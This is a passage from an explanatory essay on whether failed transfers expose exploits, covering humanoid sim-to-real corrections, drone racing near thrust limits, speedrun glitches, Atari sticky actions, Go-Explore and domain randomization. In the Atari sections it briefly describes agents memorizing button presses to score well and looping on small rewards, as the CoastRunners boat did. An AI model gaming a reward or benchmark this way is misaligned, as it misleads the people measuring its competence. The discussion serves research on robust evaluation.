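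These successes also don't show what share of failed movements are legitimate. Gao and colleagues chose movements that were safe to attempt, representative of the robot's abilities and visibly worse on the real robot. Researchers have good reasons to choose movements they hope to correct, and a paper about a correction method will naturally feature its successes. To estimate the share, someone would have to follow up every failure in an unselected set of movements.

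### When recovery fails or the movement changes

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the correction may be at fault. *HumanoidNDM* tests a striding movement in simulation with extra weight on the robot. Fine-tuning reduced the position error by only about 2%, and the method from *ASAP* did no better. A policy trained with the weight from the start had an error 21% lower than the original, so the robot could clearly perform the movement better than it did after either correction.

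Learned corrections can also be wrong. To compare simulated and real movement, Fey and colleagues have to place the simulated robot in the same state as the real one, but raising the body by 2 mm in their simulator cuts the force on the feet by about half. In one test between simulators, they compared corrections learned from poorly placed and well-placed starting positions. Policies trained with the poor correction stayed up for 20 seconds in 49.8% of trials, compared with 96.7% for the good one, so someone who had tried only the poor correction could have blamed the policies.

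The corrections in *ASAP* and *Contact-UAN* change the motor commands but not the simulator's model of contact, so they may be unable to fix a gait that failed because the robot's feet slipped. Anyone who concludes from a failed recovery that a movement was an exploit should first be able to name the false effect it used and show that the movement stops working in simulation when only that effect is removed.

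Retraining can also produce a robot that does the task with a different movement. The new movement's success doesn't show whether the old one was sound. For example, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe a six-legged robot that lost the use of part of its body and found a good way to walk again within about a dozen trials, by choosing from thousands of gaits generated in advance. The same limitation applies to training that starts from a reference movement and lets the policy depart from it, as in the throwing experiments.

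Deciding whether two movements are the same takes some judgment. For a gait, an engineer could compare the order in which the feet touch the ground and how long the body is in the air. The engineer could also correct the simulator in small steps and retrain after each one. A movement that was only mistuned should usually change gradually, while one that depended on a false force should at some point stop working or be replaced by another. Even a sudden change would not be conclusive, because an optimizer will switch from a gait that still works as soon as a different one scores slightly higher.

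## Racing drones flown at the limit of their motors

When a fast robot movement fails, engineers can often fix it by slowing it down a little. In a race, slowing down worsens the lap time, which is the score. The fastest lap leaves no motor power in reserve to correct an error, and experiments with racing drones have measured how much keeping some in reserve slows the lap.

### Full thrust, then full braking

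Suppose a vehicle must travel a distance D in a straight line, starting and finishing at rest, and can accelerate or brake at no more than a. The fastest plan is to accelerate at a to the halfway point and brake at a for the rest. Engineers call this *bang-bang* control because the command jumps from one limit to the other. No other plan that stops in time has the vehicle moving faster at any point along the line. The vehicle reaches a top speed of √(aD), and the trip takes 2√(D/a).

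Now suppose the brakes are 5% weaker than planned. Stopping from a speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the vehicle needs

aD / (2 × 0.95a) ≈ 0.526D

but has only 0.5D left. It overshoots by about 2.6% of D and passes its target at 22% of its top speed. A controller could detect the problem soon after braking starts, but the brakes are already fully on.

If the engineer plans as though the limit were 0.9a, the weak brakes can still supply more than the plan needs, so the vehicle can stop on target, but the trip takes about 5.4% longer. An engineer who measured the brakes' exact strength could instead start braking 48.7% of the way along and add only 1.3% to the trip time.

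A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can push only along its own axis, so it has to tilt before it can accelerate in a new direction. It tilts by running some rotors faster than others. As Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021) explain in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, the same four rotors supply both the push and the turn, and each has a maximum thrust. When all four are at their maximum, the drone cannot turn unless at least one slows down.

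### Following a timetable or heading for the gate

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of controller on the same course. *Trajectory tracking* calculates the fastest flight in advance, which takes hours, and then keeps the drone as close as possible to its planned position at each moment. *Contouring control* fixes the path but adjusts the timing during the flight. The third controller, a policy trained with reinforcement learning, had no planned path and was rewarded for getting closer to the center of the next gate.

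The researchers built all three on the same simple model of the drone. They tested them from 50 starting positions in simulation, first on that model with some variation in thrust and drag, then on a more realistic one. Finally, they flew a real drone.

| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
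| Realistic model | no successful laps | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no successful laps | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking had the best lap time on the model it was designed for, but crashed the real drone immediately after launch. The drone left its planned path while already at full thrust, so it had no spare thrust to correct the error. Foehn's team had avoided this by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every lap then succeeded, but the time rose to 6.12 seconds. Since the same strategy works when it has thrust in reserve, the crash is poor evidence that the faster version was illegitimate.

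The learned policy flew a real lap in 5.35 seconds, so holding back thrust is not the only way to survive an error. To find out why, Song and colleagues trained two policies with the same learning algorithm, without randomizing the drone's properties for either. On the realistic model, the policy rewarded for following the planned trajectory failed, while the one rewarded for progress toward the gates flew through all of them.

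The straight-line example suggests a reason, which is that a controller that can arrive late tolerates errors that would make one that follows a fixed schedule fail. Suppose the motors are 5% weak in both directions, as they might be with a tired battery. A vehicle that starts braking at the halfway *point* is moving more slowly when it gets there, so it stops on target and arrives 2.6% late, while one that starts braking at the halfway *time* stops 5% short.

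Song and colleagues then put a gate-progress policy on a more powerful drone. The drone reached full throttle, 108 km/h and more than 12 times the acceleration of gravity, and completed all 15 laps. In one flight an old battery lost so much voltage that the laps took longer, but the drone stayed on course. So a controller that uses all the available thrust can still have some margin for lost power, provided it can slow down instead of leaving its course. It has less margin near a gate, where the drone has to fit through the opening however late it arrives.

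### Swift's wins and losses

Song's drone relied on cameras around the arena to track its position. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race human champions on equal terms with only onboard sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift's policy did not take the opponent into account, so it kept flying for the fastest expected time even with a clear lead, when a human pilot could slow down to reduce the risk of a crash.

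Swift also depended on conditions that its human opponents did not need. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. The human pilots could crash at full speed and keep racing if the drone still flew, which Swift had never learned to do.

The policy was fitted to the track. After training it in simulation, the engineers recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the data to correct the simulator's dynamics and sensor readings, and trained the policy further. They then compared it in simulation with three controllers that lacked this step: a learned policy, a learned policy with randomized training, and a time-optimal trajectory tracker. All three completed the course under ideal conditions, and the tracker was the fastest of all. None of the three could finish a lap when either the dynamics or the sensor readings were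 made realistic.

That result is worse than Song's, in which a policy trained without real data coped well with realistic dynamics, so learned racing policies clearly don't always fail on transfer. But Kaufmann and colleagues show that failure can be the normal outcome for a group of ordinary methods, and nothing suggests that all three methods relied on a cheat.

### One network for two drones

*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025), from Delft University of Technology, is the clearest example of the performance lost when a controller has to tolerate a different drone. The researchers used two racing quadcopters, one with 3-inch propellers and the other with 5-inch. The smaller drone has about half the thrust for its weight, its motors spin about 50% faster, and its rotors are less than half as effective at pitching it forward or back.

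The course was a figure eight with seven gates, each 1.5 meters square. Every policy was a small neural network that took in the drone's state and the positions of the next gates and sent a command to each motor. Training rewarded progress toward the next gate, with a small penalty for fast rotation and a large one for a collision.

The researchers trained nine policies. For one general policy, they drew the simulated drone's properties from ranges wide enough to include both real drones. They tuned the other eight to a particular drone, four for each, and randomly varied each of that drone's measured properties by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% in simulation. The 0% policies trained only on the nominal model.

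Each tuned policy flew its own drone, and the general policy flew both. Each made three 12-second flights on a single battery charge, so the battery was nearly empty during the last flight. The table gives the averages.

| Policy | 3-inch drone: gates passed | 3-inch drone: mean speed (m/s) | 5-inch drone: gates passed | 5-inch drone: mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 6.4 | 46 | 7.8 |
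| Tuned, 30% variation | 37 | 6.4 | 42 | 7.0 |
| Tuned, 20% variation | 35 | 6.5 | 48 | 8.1 |
| Tuned, 10% variation | 39 | 7.1 | 46 | 8.7 |
| Tuned, no variation | 6 | 6.5 | 10 | 7.3 |

On both drones, the general policy was about 10% slower on average than the fastest tuned policy that worked. The number of gates passed is a better measure of racing than speed, because a drone can fly fast along a needlessly long path. The general policy passed 20% fewer gates on the small drone but only 5% fewer on the large one, where it passed more than the policy tuned with 30% variation.

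The tuned policies were fast, but they almost always crashed when transferred to the other drone. Ferede and colleagues tested this transfer only in simulation, with 1,000 flights for each policy. Policies tuned to the large drone crashed in every flight on the small one, and those tuned to the small drone crashed in at least 99.8% of flights on the large one. The general policy crashed in 5.4% of flights on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one.

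Even 30% variation did not help, because the two drones' training conditions still did not overlap. On the researchers' scale, thrust is 14.3 for the small drone and 27.1 for the large one, so 30% variation raises the small drone's thrust to at most 18.6 and lowers the large drone's to no less than 19.0.

If a tester used the change of drone as an invariance test, all eight tuned policies would fail, so failure would not be evidence of an exploit. The same is true of the X-29's controllers. A defender of the test could reasonably object that almost doubling the thrust is not a modest change, just as doubling gravity would not be for a walking robot. However, Ferede and colleagues note that human pilots easily adapt to different drones.

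The policies with no variation make a better counterexample because they failed on the very drones they were tuned to. If they had scored well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator's nominal model, varying that model by 10% should have lowered the scores by much more than a gate or two. In simulated copies of the real flights, however, both policies for the small drone passed 46 gates. For the large drone, the policy without variation passed 59 or 60 and the policy with 10% variation passed 58. On the real drones, the policies with 10% variation passed 39 and 46 gates, and they lost at most one gate by the last flight as the battery ran down.

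Flying near the limit probably contributes to the failure. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) tested a small quadcopter for positional accuracy instead of racing speed, and the quadcopter flew level and stably even when its controller had trained without variation. Too much variation made the controller considerably worse, and the paper recommends 10% to 20%.

None of Ferede's policies came close to the theoretical limit. The fastest possible lap for the large drone, ignoring air resistance, takes 1.07 seconds, while the best policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. Most of the difference comes from the reward, which draws the drone toward the middle of each gate, whereas the optimal path passes close to the edges. An optimal path constrained to pass through the centers takes 1.53 seconds. The reward therefore unintentionally led the policies to keep a margin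 at the gates, and Ferede and colleagues suggest changing it so that drones fly closer to the edges.

### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, a team from the same laboratory entered an international competition in Abu Dhabi, where each drone had to fly two laps through 11 gates using one camera and its onboard motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which won the time trial for autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament against human pilots. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human run in the knockout rounds took 19.14 seconds.

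The team had brought a range of networks, named after their best times in whole seconds. M23 was the most reliable and completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven. The team then retrained M17 to produce M16, its fastest network. During training, thrust varied by up to 50% from its nominal value for M23, 40% for M17 and 15% for M16. The networks were also trained with different rewards, so the narrower range accounts for only part of the extra speed.

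In simulation, all of them finished about 90% of the time when the engineers varied every property of the drone by up to 30%. By that measure, M17 was about as robust as M23. M17's way of flying was sound, but it crashed twice in real flights for a reason the simulation left out. In the hardest turns, acceleration and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the drone lost track of its position. The engineers changed the software to substitute a calculated acceleration whenever this happened, and the remaining three flights succeeded.

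Bahnam and colleagues also entered a race with four autonomous drones in the air at once. Their drone could not detect the others, and it crashed into a slower one while lapping the field.

### Unfamiliar tracks and crowded races

Changing the course can also perturb a racing policy. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested policies that had each trained on one track, and none completed any unfamiliar track. In one case, the researchers added a gate on the path the drone was already flying. The drone would have passed through the gate if it had stayed on that path, but the unfamiliar input made it crash.

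Green and colleagues also trained one policy on a constantly changing set of tracks. It completed 69.8% of unfamiliar tracks and all four of the standard tracks on which they flew a real drone. They conclude that a policy can generalize without a fundamental loss of performance, but the general policy's lap times were about 15% longer than those of policies trained for each track, with the difference ranging from 9% on one track to 37% on another.

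Learning to avoid other drones can slow a racing drone much less than learning to cope with weaker motors. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 64,000 races between four drones. Policies trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds a lap but failed to finish most of their races. When four copies of the same policy started together, they all chose the same line, and there was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. Policies trained against a varied set of opponents finished far more often and averaged 4.96 seconds, only 0.6% slower. A drone can avoid collisions mostly by leaving room at the right moment, but to cope with weaker motors it has to keep thrust or time in reserve throughout the lap.

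Crashes still decide races between the best drones and pilots. In January 2026, the Abu Dhabi competition's second season ended with a best-of-nine match between the human champion Minchan Kim and a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research center. The institute's team had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to the news agency Bernama. The match was tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race and could not recover (DroneDJ, 2026).

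### What the race rules reward

In the 2025 time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted, so a crash did little harm if the drone could fly again. M17 succeeded in five of seven attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three tries is about 98%, but the chance of three successes in a row, which a knockout may require, is about 36%.

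The Delft team nevertheless kept to its fastest networks in the knockout. None of its three human opponents finished a heat against it, and in the final neither drone finished. A slower network that finished every heat would have won the tournament, unless the pilots crashed because they were chasing a faster drone, which is quite possible. In the real races that Geles and colleagues staged, a five-time Swiss champion completed every solo run but averaged only 53% of the distance in one-on-one races, where he took growing risks to catch up.

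The engineers knowingly chose M16 to win races and a safer, slower network to collect data. After a crash or repair, the camera often sat at a slightly different angle, so they flew a lap with one of the safer networks and used the images to recalibrate. The organizers did want some kinds of robustness. They banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track, so the drones had to fly with imperfect estimates of their own position and the positions of the gates.

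But the organizers ranked the time-trial runs by time alone, which favors whoever finishes with the least in reserve. In the straight-line example, whenever the brakes work as planned, the driver who holds back 10% loses to the one who holds back nothing. Organizers who wanted more tolerance could score the average of ten runs or reveal the course on the day. Geles and colleagues similarly note that their crash-prone solo policies took more first places than any others and might still be the right choice when only first place counts.

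## Frame-precise play in video games

Competitive video game players, like drone racers, try to finish in the shortest time under written rules. Some of their fastest moves work only if the player presses a button within a specific sixtieth of a second, and some exploit programming errors, which the rules explicitly allow.

### Frames, emulators and speedruns

A game shows a series of still pictures called *frames*, usually about 60 a second on older Nintendo and Atari consoles. A move is *frame-perfect* if it works only when an input takes effect on one exact frame, which lasts about 17 milliseconds.

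An *emulator* is a program that imitates a console on another computer, much as a simulator imitates a robot. It also lets players do things a console does not, such as advancing one frame at a time or saving and reloading the state of a game. Many older games are *deterministic* in an emulator, which means the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same result.

*Speedrunners* compete to finish a game as fast as possible. As Jaffray (2016) explains in *Making a PICO-8 TAS*, the makers of a *tool-assisted speedrun* (TAS) try to find out how fast a game could be finished without human limits. They assemble a list of inputs in an emulator, often frame by frame, and play it back.

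### The flagpole glitch

In the Nintendo game Super Mario Bros., the player usually ends a level by grabbing a flagpole and waiting while the flag comes down. Polygon describes the *flagpole glitch*, in which Mario slips into the block that holds the flag and finishes the level without lowering it. The glitch is very difficult because the player has to time the inputs and control Mario's position to a fraction of a pixel.

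According to TechSpot, Super Mario Bros. checks only once every 21 frames, or 0.35 seconds, whether the player has completed a level, so saving a few frames gains either nothing or a full 0.35 seconds. In 2021 a player called Niftski used the glitch in one more level than the previous record holder had, and entered the final level exactly 0.35 seconds ahead. *Super Mario Bros. on NES has a new, 'impossible' world record* reports a final margin of 0.282 seconds, so he must have lost about four frames in the last level.

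That level has no 21-frame buffer, so each lost frame adds to the final time. GamesRadar reports that by 2023 Niftski had matched the ideal time in each of the seven levels before it. He then needed 490 days to improve his record by four frames, to 4:54.565, which was still 18 frames slower than what players consider the fastest possible time.

Speedrunners race in *categories*, each with its own rules. These records belong to "any%", which allows glitches. A "glitchless" category bans them, including the flagpole glitch, but allows moves that are hard to time. According to GamesRadar, Niftski has considered repeating an extremely tricky way of gaining speed throughout the final level in his glitchless runs. The fastest-acceleration trick is legal in both categories.

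The flagpole glitch relies on a programming error, but that error is part of the task in any% because the speedrunners who set up the race know how the glitch works and chose to allow it. A player who used it in glitchless would be cheating. Someone who judges by the intentions of Nintendo's programmers, who did not set up the race, could still call the glitch an exploit in any%.

Players who accept the glitch still decide when it is worth the risk. Motherboard compares a record by the player Kosmic with an earlier one by a rival, Darbian. Both used the glitch in the first level, but Kosmic also used it in level 4-1 and skipped it in 8-3, while Darbian did the reverse. They entered the last level with identical times, and Kosmic finished four frames faster.

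### Replaying a run on a real console

Some hobbyists test tool-assisted runs on real hardware by connecting a *replay device*, which replaces the controller and feeds the recorded inputs to the console. TASVideos, a website devoted to such runs, explains in its guide that the device usually keeps time by counting each time the console reads the controller. The device does not monitor the screen and cannot correct a mistake. If it loses its place, every later input arrives at the wrong moment, which players call a *desync*.

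Runs for the Nintendo 64 often fail in this way. When the console takes too long to draw a new frame, it shows the previous one again, and most games keep reading the controller during these *lag frames*. If an emulator's timing is slightly off, it produces a different number of lag frames than the console, so the device sends inputs too early or too late. TASVideos warns that existing Nintendo 64 runs are unlikely to work on the console for this reason, even as emulators improve.

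Super Mario 64 is an exception. It reads the controller once per pass through its main program loop, however long the picture takes to draw, so the device can stay in step despite the emulator's errors. The guide lists only two other Nintendo 64 games as working, Mario Kart 64 and Mortal Kombat 3. Success on the console therefore depends heavily on how each game reads the controller, which is unrelated to whether the run follows the rules.

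A run can also be this sensitive without using glitches. The player MrWint made a glitchless tool-assisted run of Pokémon Crystal, a Game Boy Color game. *Tool Assisted Speedrun Using Game Boy Interface*, a post by Bob on the website RetroRGB, describes the run's first complete replay on original hardware, which was over an hour longer than any other replay TASVideos had published. To get the replay to work, MrWint used a series of quick test runs to refine an estimate of the real-time clock. The retuned run that eventually worked used no glitches, like the attempts before it.

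Better emulators can't prevent every desync. In *Console De-Verified*, a forum discussion about replays that work inconsistently, one contributor doubts that any change to the emulator or the run would help. Another contributor, Alyosha, notes that even games for the original Nintendo console can have trouble with uninitialized memory, whose contents are not fixed when the power comes on.

A desync could still expose an exploit. If an emulator mistakenly let Mario walk through a wall that is solid on the console, a run that used the mistake would fail on hardware. But it would look much like a legitimate run that failed because of one extra lag frame. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find the first moment when playback on the emulator and the console differed, and work out why.

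### The Brute and sticky actions

Memorized inputs are also a problem in AI research. The Arcade Learning Environment lets learning algorithms play dozens of Atari 2600 games through an emulator, so that researchers can measure their general competence. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the original console had no source of randomness and that each game starts in the same state. An algorithm can therefore score well by memorizing a good sequence of button presses.

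Some of the same researchers had built an algorithm called the *Brute* to do that. It records every sequence of actions it tries and what followed. Because the game is deterministic, one try is enough to learn an action's result. The Brute replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

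To stop this, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. On each frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 and otherwise carries out the player's new action. They then compared the Brute with DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions from the screen image. The table gives average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
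|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions work very well for detecting memorization. With sticky actions, the Brute lost 62% to 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11% and did slightly better in two games. A simpler learning method using hand-designed features lost 1% to 19%.

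Each algorithm trained from scratch in the version in which it was scored, so this was not a zero-shot test. The Brute failed even though it had 50 million frames to adapt. Sticky actions constantly took it into new sequences for which it had nothing stored, and it could not recognize that similar pictures called for similar actions.

Whether the Brute cheats depends on what it is used for. It earns its points by pressing buttons that any player could press. If the goal were to find the best list of inputs, it would be a respectable, if crude, way to make a tool-assisted run. The researchers objected because they wanted to measure competence that would carry over to other problems, which a memorized list does not provide.

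Machado and colleagues intended sticky actions not to affect the performance of any algorithm that doesn't rely on determinism. Later results suggest they didn't entirely succeed. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for this kind of research, compares DQN and a stronger successor, Rainbow, with and without sticky actions. Both typically scored lower with sticky actions, although Rainbow still outperformed DQN and its score on Space Invaders rose.

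Sticky actions can also defeat an algorithm that memorizes nothing. *Curiosity-driven* algorithms reward an agent for reaching situations it failed to predict, which encourages exploration. Randomly repeated actions have less predictable results, so the agent can collect this reward without going anywhere new. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested one such algorithm, BYOL-Explore, on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with traps, enemies and locked doors. With sticky actions and no reward except curiosity, its exploration stalled immediately. A modified version that allowed for unpredictable events explored most of the rooms.

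### The odds of hitting an exact frame

DQN tolerates sticky actions partly because most of what it does in these games does not need to happen on an exact frame. For frame-perfect play, the odds are much worse. Suppose that a plan contains n inputs, that each must take effect on one exact frame, and that each differs from the action before it. Each input then has a 75% chance of taking effect on time. If a single miss ruins the plan, it survives with probability

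0.75ⁿ

This is about 5.6% for n = 10 and about 0.3% for n = 20. Sticky actions cause these failures by delaying an input by an average of only a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

Moves with slightly wider timing windows succeed much more often. If an input can take effect on either of two frames, the player can press the button on the first and hold it through the second. The input then fails only if the emulator repeats the old action on both frames. The table shows how the odds change.

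| Frames on which each input can take effect | Chance for one input | Chance for 10 inputs | Chance for 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 94% | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% | 73% |

A player who reads the screen perfectly has the same 75% chance as one who follows a memorized list, because whether the emulator repeats the old action doesn't depend on why the player pressed the button. Pressing one frame early to allow for the delay doesn't help either, because the input will usually take effect one frame early.

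Skill makes a difference only after a miss. A player following a memorized list of inputs continues out of step with the game, while a skilled player notices the miss and responds. If the game always allows another try, the skilled player needs about 27 tries on average to complete 20 frame-perfect inputs, only seven more than without noise. If a miss takes the player's last life, the skilled player does no better than the one following the list.

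Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to a fixed random delay because the player can recover by changing its action. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong move can send the character over the edge. A player who sees the character approaching the edge can switch to doing nothing, and the unwanted action will probably stop in time. This helps with mistakes that unfold over several frames, but not when the player's only chance lasts for one frame.

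Most Atari agents don't attempt frame-perfect play. They commonly choose an action only once every four or five frames, and the emulator applies it on each frame until the next choice. If sticky actions repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 on each frame, the chance that a new action never takes effect during a four-frame interval is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Such an agent's high score under sticky actions is therefore little evidence of how a more precise player would perform.

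### Go-Explore

The Go-Explore algorithm began with memorized inputs and ended with policies that could cope with sticky actions. Its developers, then at Uber, applied it to Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are so rare that random play hardly ever finds any. Pitfall has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so most algorithms learned to stand still.

The first phase searches the deterministic game:

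1. Choose a situation from an archive of those reached so far.
2. Load the saved emulator state for that situation.
3. Take mostly random actions from there, and add any new situations to the archive along with the inputs that led to them.
4. If these inputs reach a known situation with a better score, replace the old list.

The result is a list of inputs, much like a tool-assisted run and just as brittle. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, say that such a list fails if the game starts with a random pause of up to 30 frames. The second phase, which they call *robustification*, therefore trains a neural network to play the game, using the best lists as demonstrations and adding random disturbances.

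At first, the only disturbances were the pauses at the start. After other researchers asked about sticky actions, the team tested the finished networks with them and then trained new networks with sticky actions included. "Game knowledge" in the table means the search sorted situations by details such as the character's room and position instead of by a shrunken picture of the screen.

| Average score | Original networks, random pauses | Original networks, sticky actions | New networks, sticky actions |
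|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, game knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The middle column shows a zero-shot test. Networks that played from the screen and had already learned to handle one kind of disturbance lost 45%, 85% and about 78% of their scores when tested with another. Two of the three would fail a test that required keeping most of the score, and the third would barely pass. All three still beat the best earlier results, so they would pass if the test required only a record score. After training with sticky actions, two of the three recovered nearly all of the loss.

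*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the work, used sticky actions for all its tests. Without game knowledge, the trained networks averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. They averaged 6,954 on Pitfall, where earlier algorithms had scored nothing under these conditions. With game knowledge, they averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million, and 102,571 on Pitfall, out of a maximum of about 112,000. When the researchers removed a time limit, one network often scored over 40 million on Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 58 hours of play.

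On Pitfall, as with the humanoid robots, a failed repair proved little. In 2018, the search found ways to collect more than 60,000 points, but the team could reliably turn only those worth about 21,000 into working networks. Lehman and colleagues suspected that this was because the networks could not tell identical-looking rooms apart, not because the longer solutions depended on determinism. Later networks scored far more than 60,000 with sticky actions.

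Ecoffet and colleagues studied 11 games without using game knowledge. The trained networks scored higher than the original lists of inputs in seven of these games and lower in three. In Gravitar, a game about piloting a spaceship, the average score fell from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the lost points may have required exact timing, but imperfect training could also have caused the drop.

### Was the deterministic phase fair?

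When Uber announced Go-Explore in November 2018, critics objected that its scores were not comparable with those of other algorithms. Those algorithms had trained with random disturbances throughout the game, while Go-Explore could reload any earlier moment and try again. The critics argued that Go-Explore had first solved an easier problem and then copied the solution.

In their December reply, Lehman and colleagues agreed that a finished policy should handle randomness during testing. But they saw no reason to require randomness during training if a simulator is available, because engineers can make almost any simulator deterministic and ultimately want a robot that works. They conceded that some problems do require learning directly in an unpredictable world, that they had not yet tested Go-Explore on such a problem, and that a different algorithm held the record for that kind of problem.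 They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

Human speedrunners make a similar distinction between practice and the final run. Kosmic practiced difficult tricks by repeatedly reloading saved moments, as many speedrunners do, but had to play the record run from start to finish. Nobody thinks less of the record because of how he practiced. The comparison favors Go-Explore if the contest is about final performance, but it doesn't settle whether the method is a fair way for an algorithm to learn, which is what many critics cared about.

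Ecoffet and colleagues later answered the second concern by building and testing a version of Go-Explore that never reloads a saved state. It trains a network to return to earlier situations by playing, so it can learn with randomness from the start. With game knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, both better than earlier algorithms and the average human. The version with the deterministic phase had scored about 18 and 5 times as much, respectively, so reloading seems to have been an advantage, although the scores of the version without it were still rising when training stopped.

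They also acknowledge that robustification can fail in an unpredictable game, where even the best possible play may be unable to repeat a lucky sequence that the search found. This was not a major obstacle in their experiments, but the 0.75ⁿ calculation shows how quickly it could become one in a game that demands many frame-perfect inputs and punishes every miss.

### The same inputs under different rules

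Timing noise hinders some tricks that a benchmark's designers would not want. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in Q\*bert that requires a perfectly timed series of actions, which sticky actions make much harder to complete. But they also describe agents that get stuck collecting small rewards in a loop and ignore what human players would consider the main goal. If the loop needs no precise timing, the agent can continue almost undisturbed under sticky actions, as the CoastRunners boat probably could.

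People who agree on every input in a run can also disagree about whether it is legitimate, because that depends on how the run is presented. In 2003 a video spread online in which a player called Morimoto finished Super Mario Bros. 3 in 11 minutes without dying. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* recounts that casual viewers could not easily tell that the video came from an emulator and not from a console. The run was impressive as a tool-assisted one, but entering it in a contest for human players would have been fraud.

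No perturbation can show whether a glitch is legal in a speedrun, because that depends on the rules of the run's category. Suppose that two players use the flagpole glitch with identical inputs, one in an any% run, where it is allowed, and the other in a glitchless run, where it is cheating. Sticky actions, or any other change to the game's timing, would be as likely to ruin one attempt as the other.

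## How randomized training favours cautious behaviour

Sticky actions add randomness to an Atari game so that memorized button presses stop working, whereas robot engineers vary the simulator during training to prepare a policy for a real robot whose exact properties they don't know. As a side effect, training may never produce a fast but precise strategy, because a safer one scores better on average, so nobody sees the fast strategy fail a test.

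### Maximizing an average over simulators

*Domain randomization* means training a policy across many simulators whose parameters are drawn at random from chosen ranges. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues list masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise among the parameters usually randomized. They trace randomized simulation back to the Monte Carlo method, published in 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during training and achieved what was arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

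Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for the full list of a simulator's parameters, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in that simulator. The engineer chooses a probability distribution ν (nu) over ξ. In the most common procedure, the program draws a new ξ from ν at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average:

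π_DR = the policy that maximizes E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from ν

A more cautious engineer could maximize the worst case instead:

π_worst = the policy that maximizes the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in the ranges

The two objectives can give very different policies. A disaster in one simulator out of a hundred may barely change the average, but the worst-case objective depends entirely on that simulator. Other methods fall in between. Muratore and colleagues mention one that maximizes a low percentile of the reward, and others that train an opponent to disturb the robot. If there is no limit on the disturbances, the opponent can make the task impossible, and then the policy learns nothing.

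The *price* of randomization is what the randomized policy gives up on the system that matters. If ξ* describes the real robot, then

price = (highest J(π, ξ*) that any policy can reach) − J(π_DR, ξ*)

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) defines the same quantity but calls it the sim-to-real gap. It differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's reward in simulation with its reward on the robot. A policy that earns 6 in both places has a performance gap of zero. If another policy could have earned 10 on the robot, the sim-to-real gap is still 4, and an engineer who checks only whether the policy transfers will not notice it.

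### A gallop that earns 10 and a trot that earns 6

Suppose a legged robot can gallop or trot. Galloping earns a reward of 10 in near-nominal conditions and 0 in all others, where the robot falls. Trotting earns 6 in all conditions. If training samples near-nominal conditions with probability p, galloping averages 10p and trotting averages 6, so trotting has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.6.

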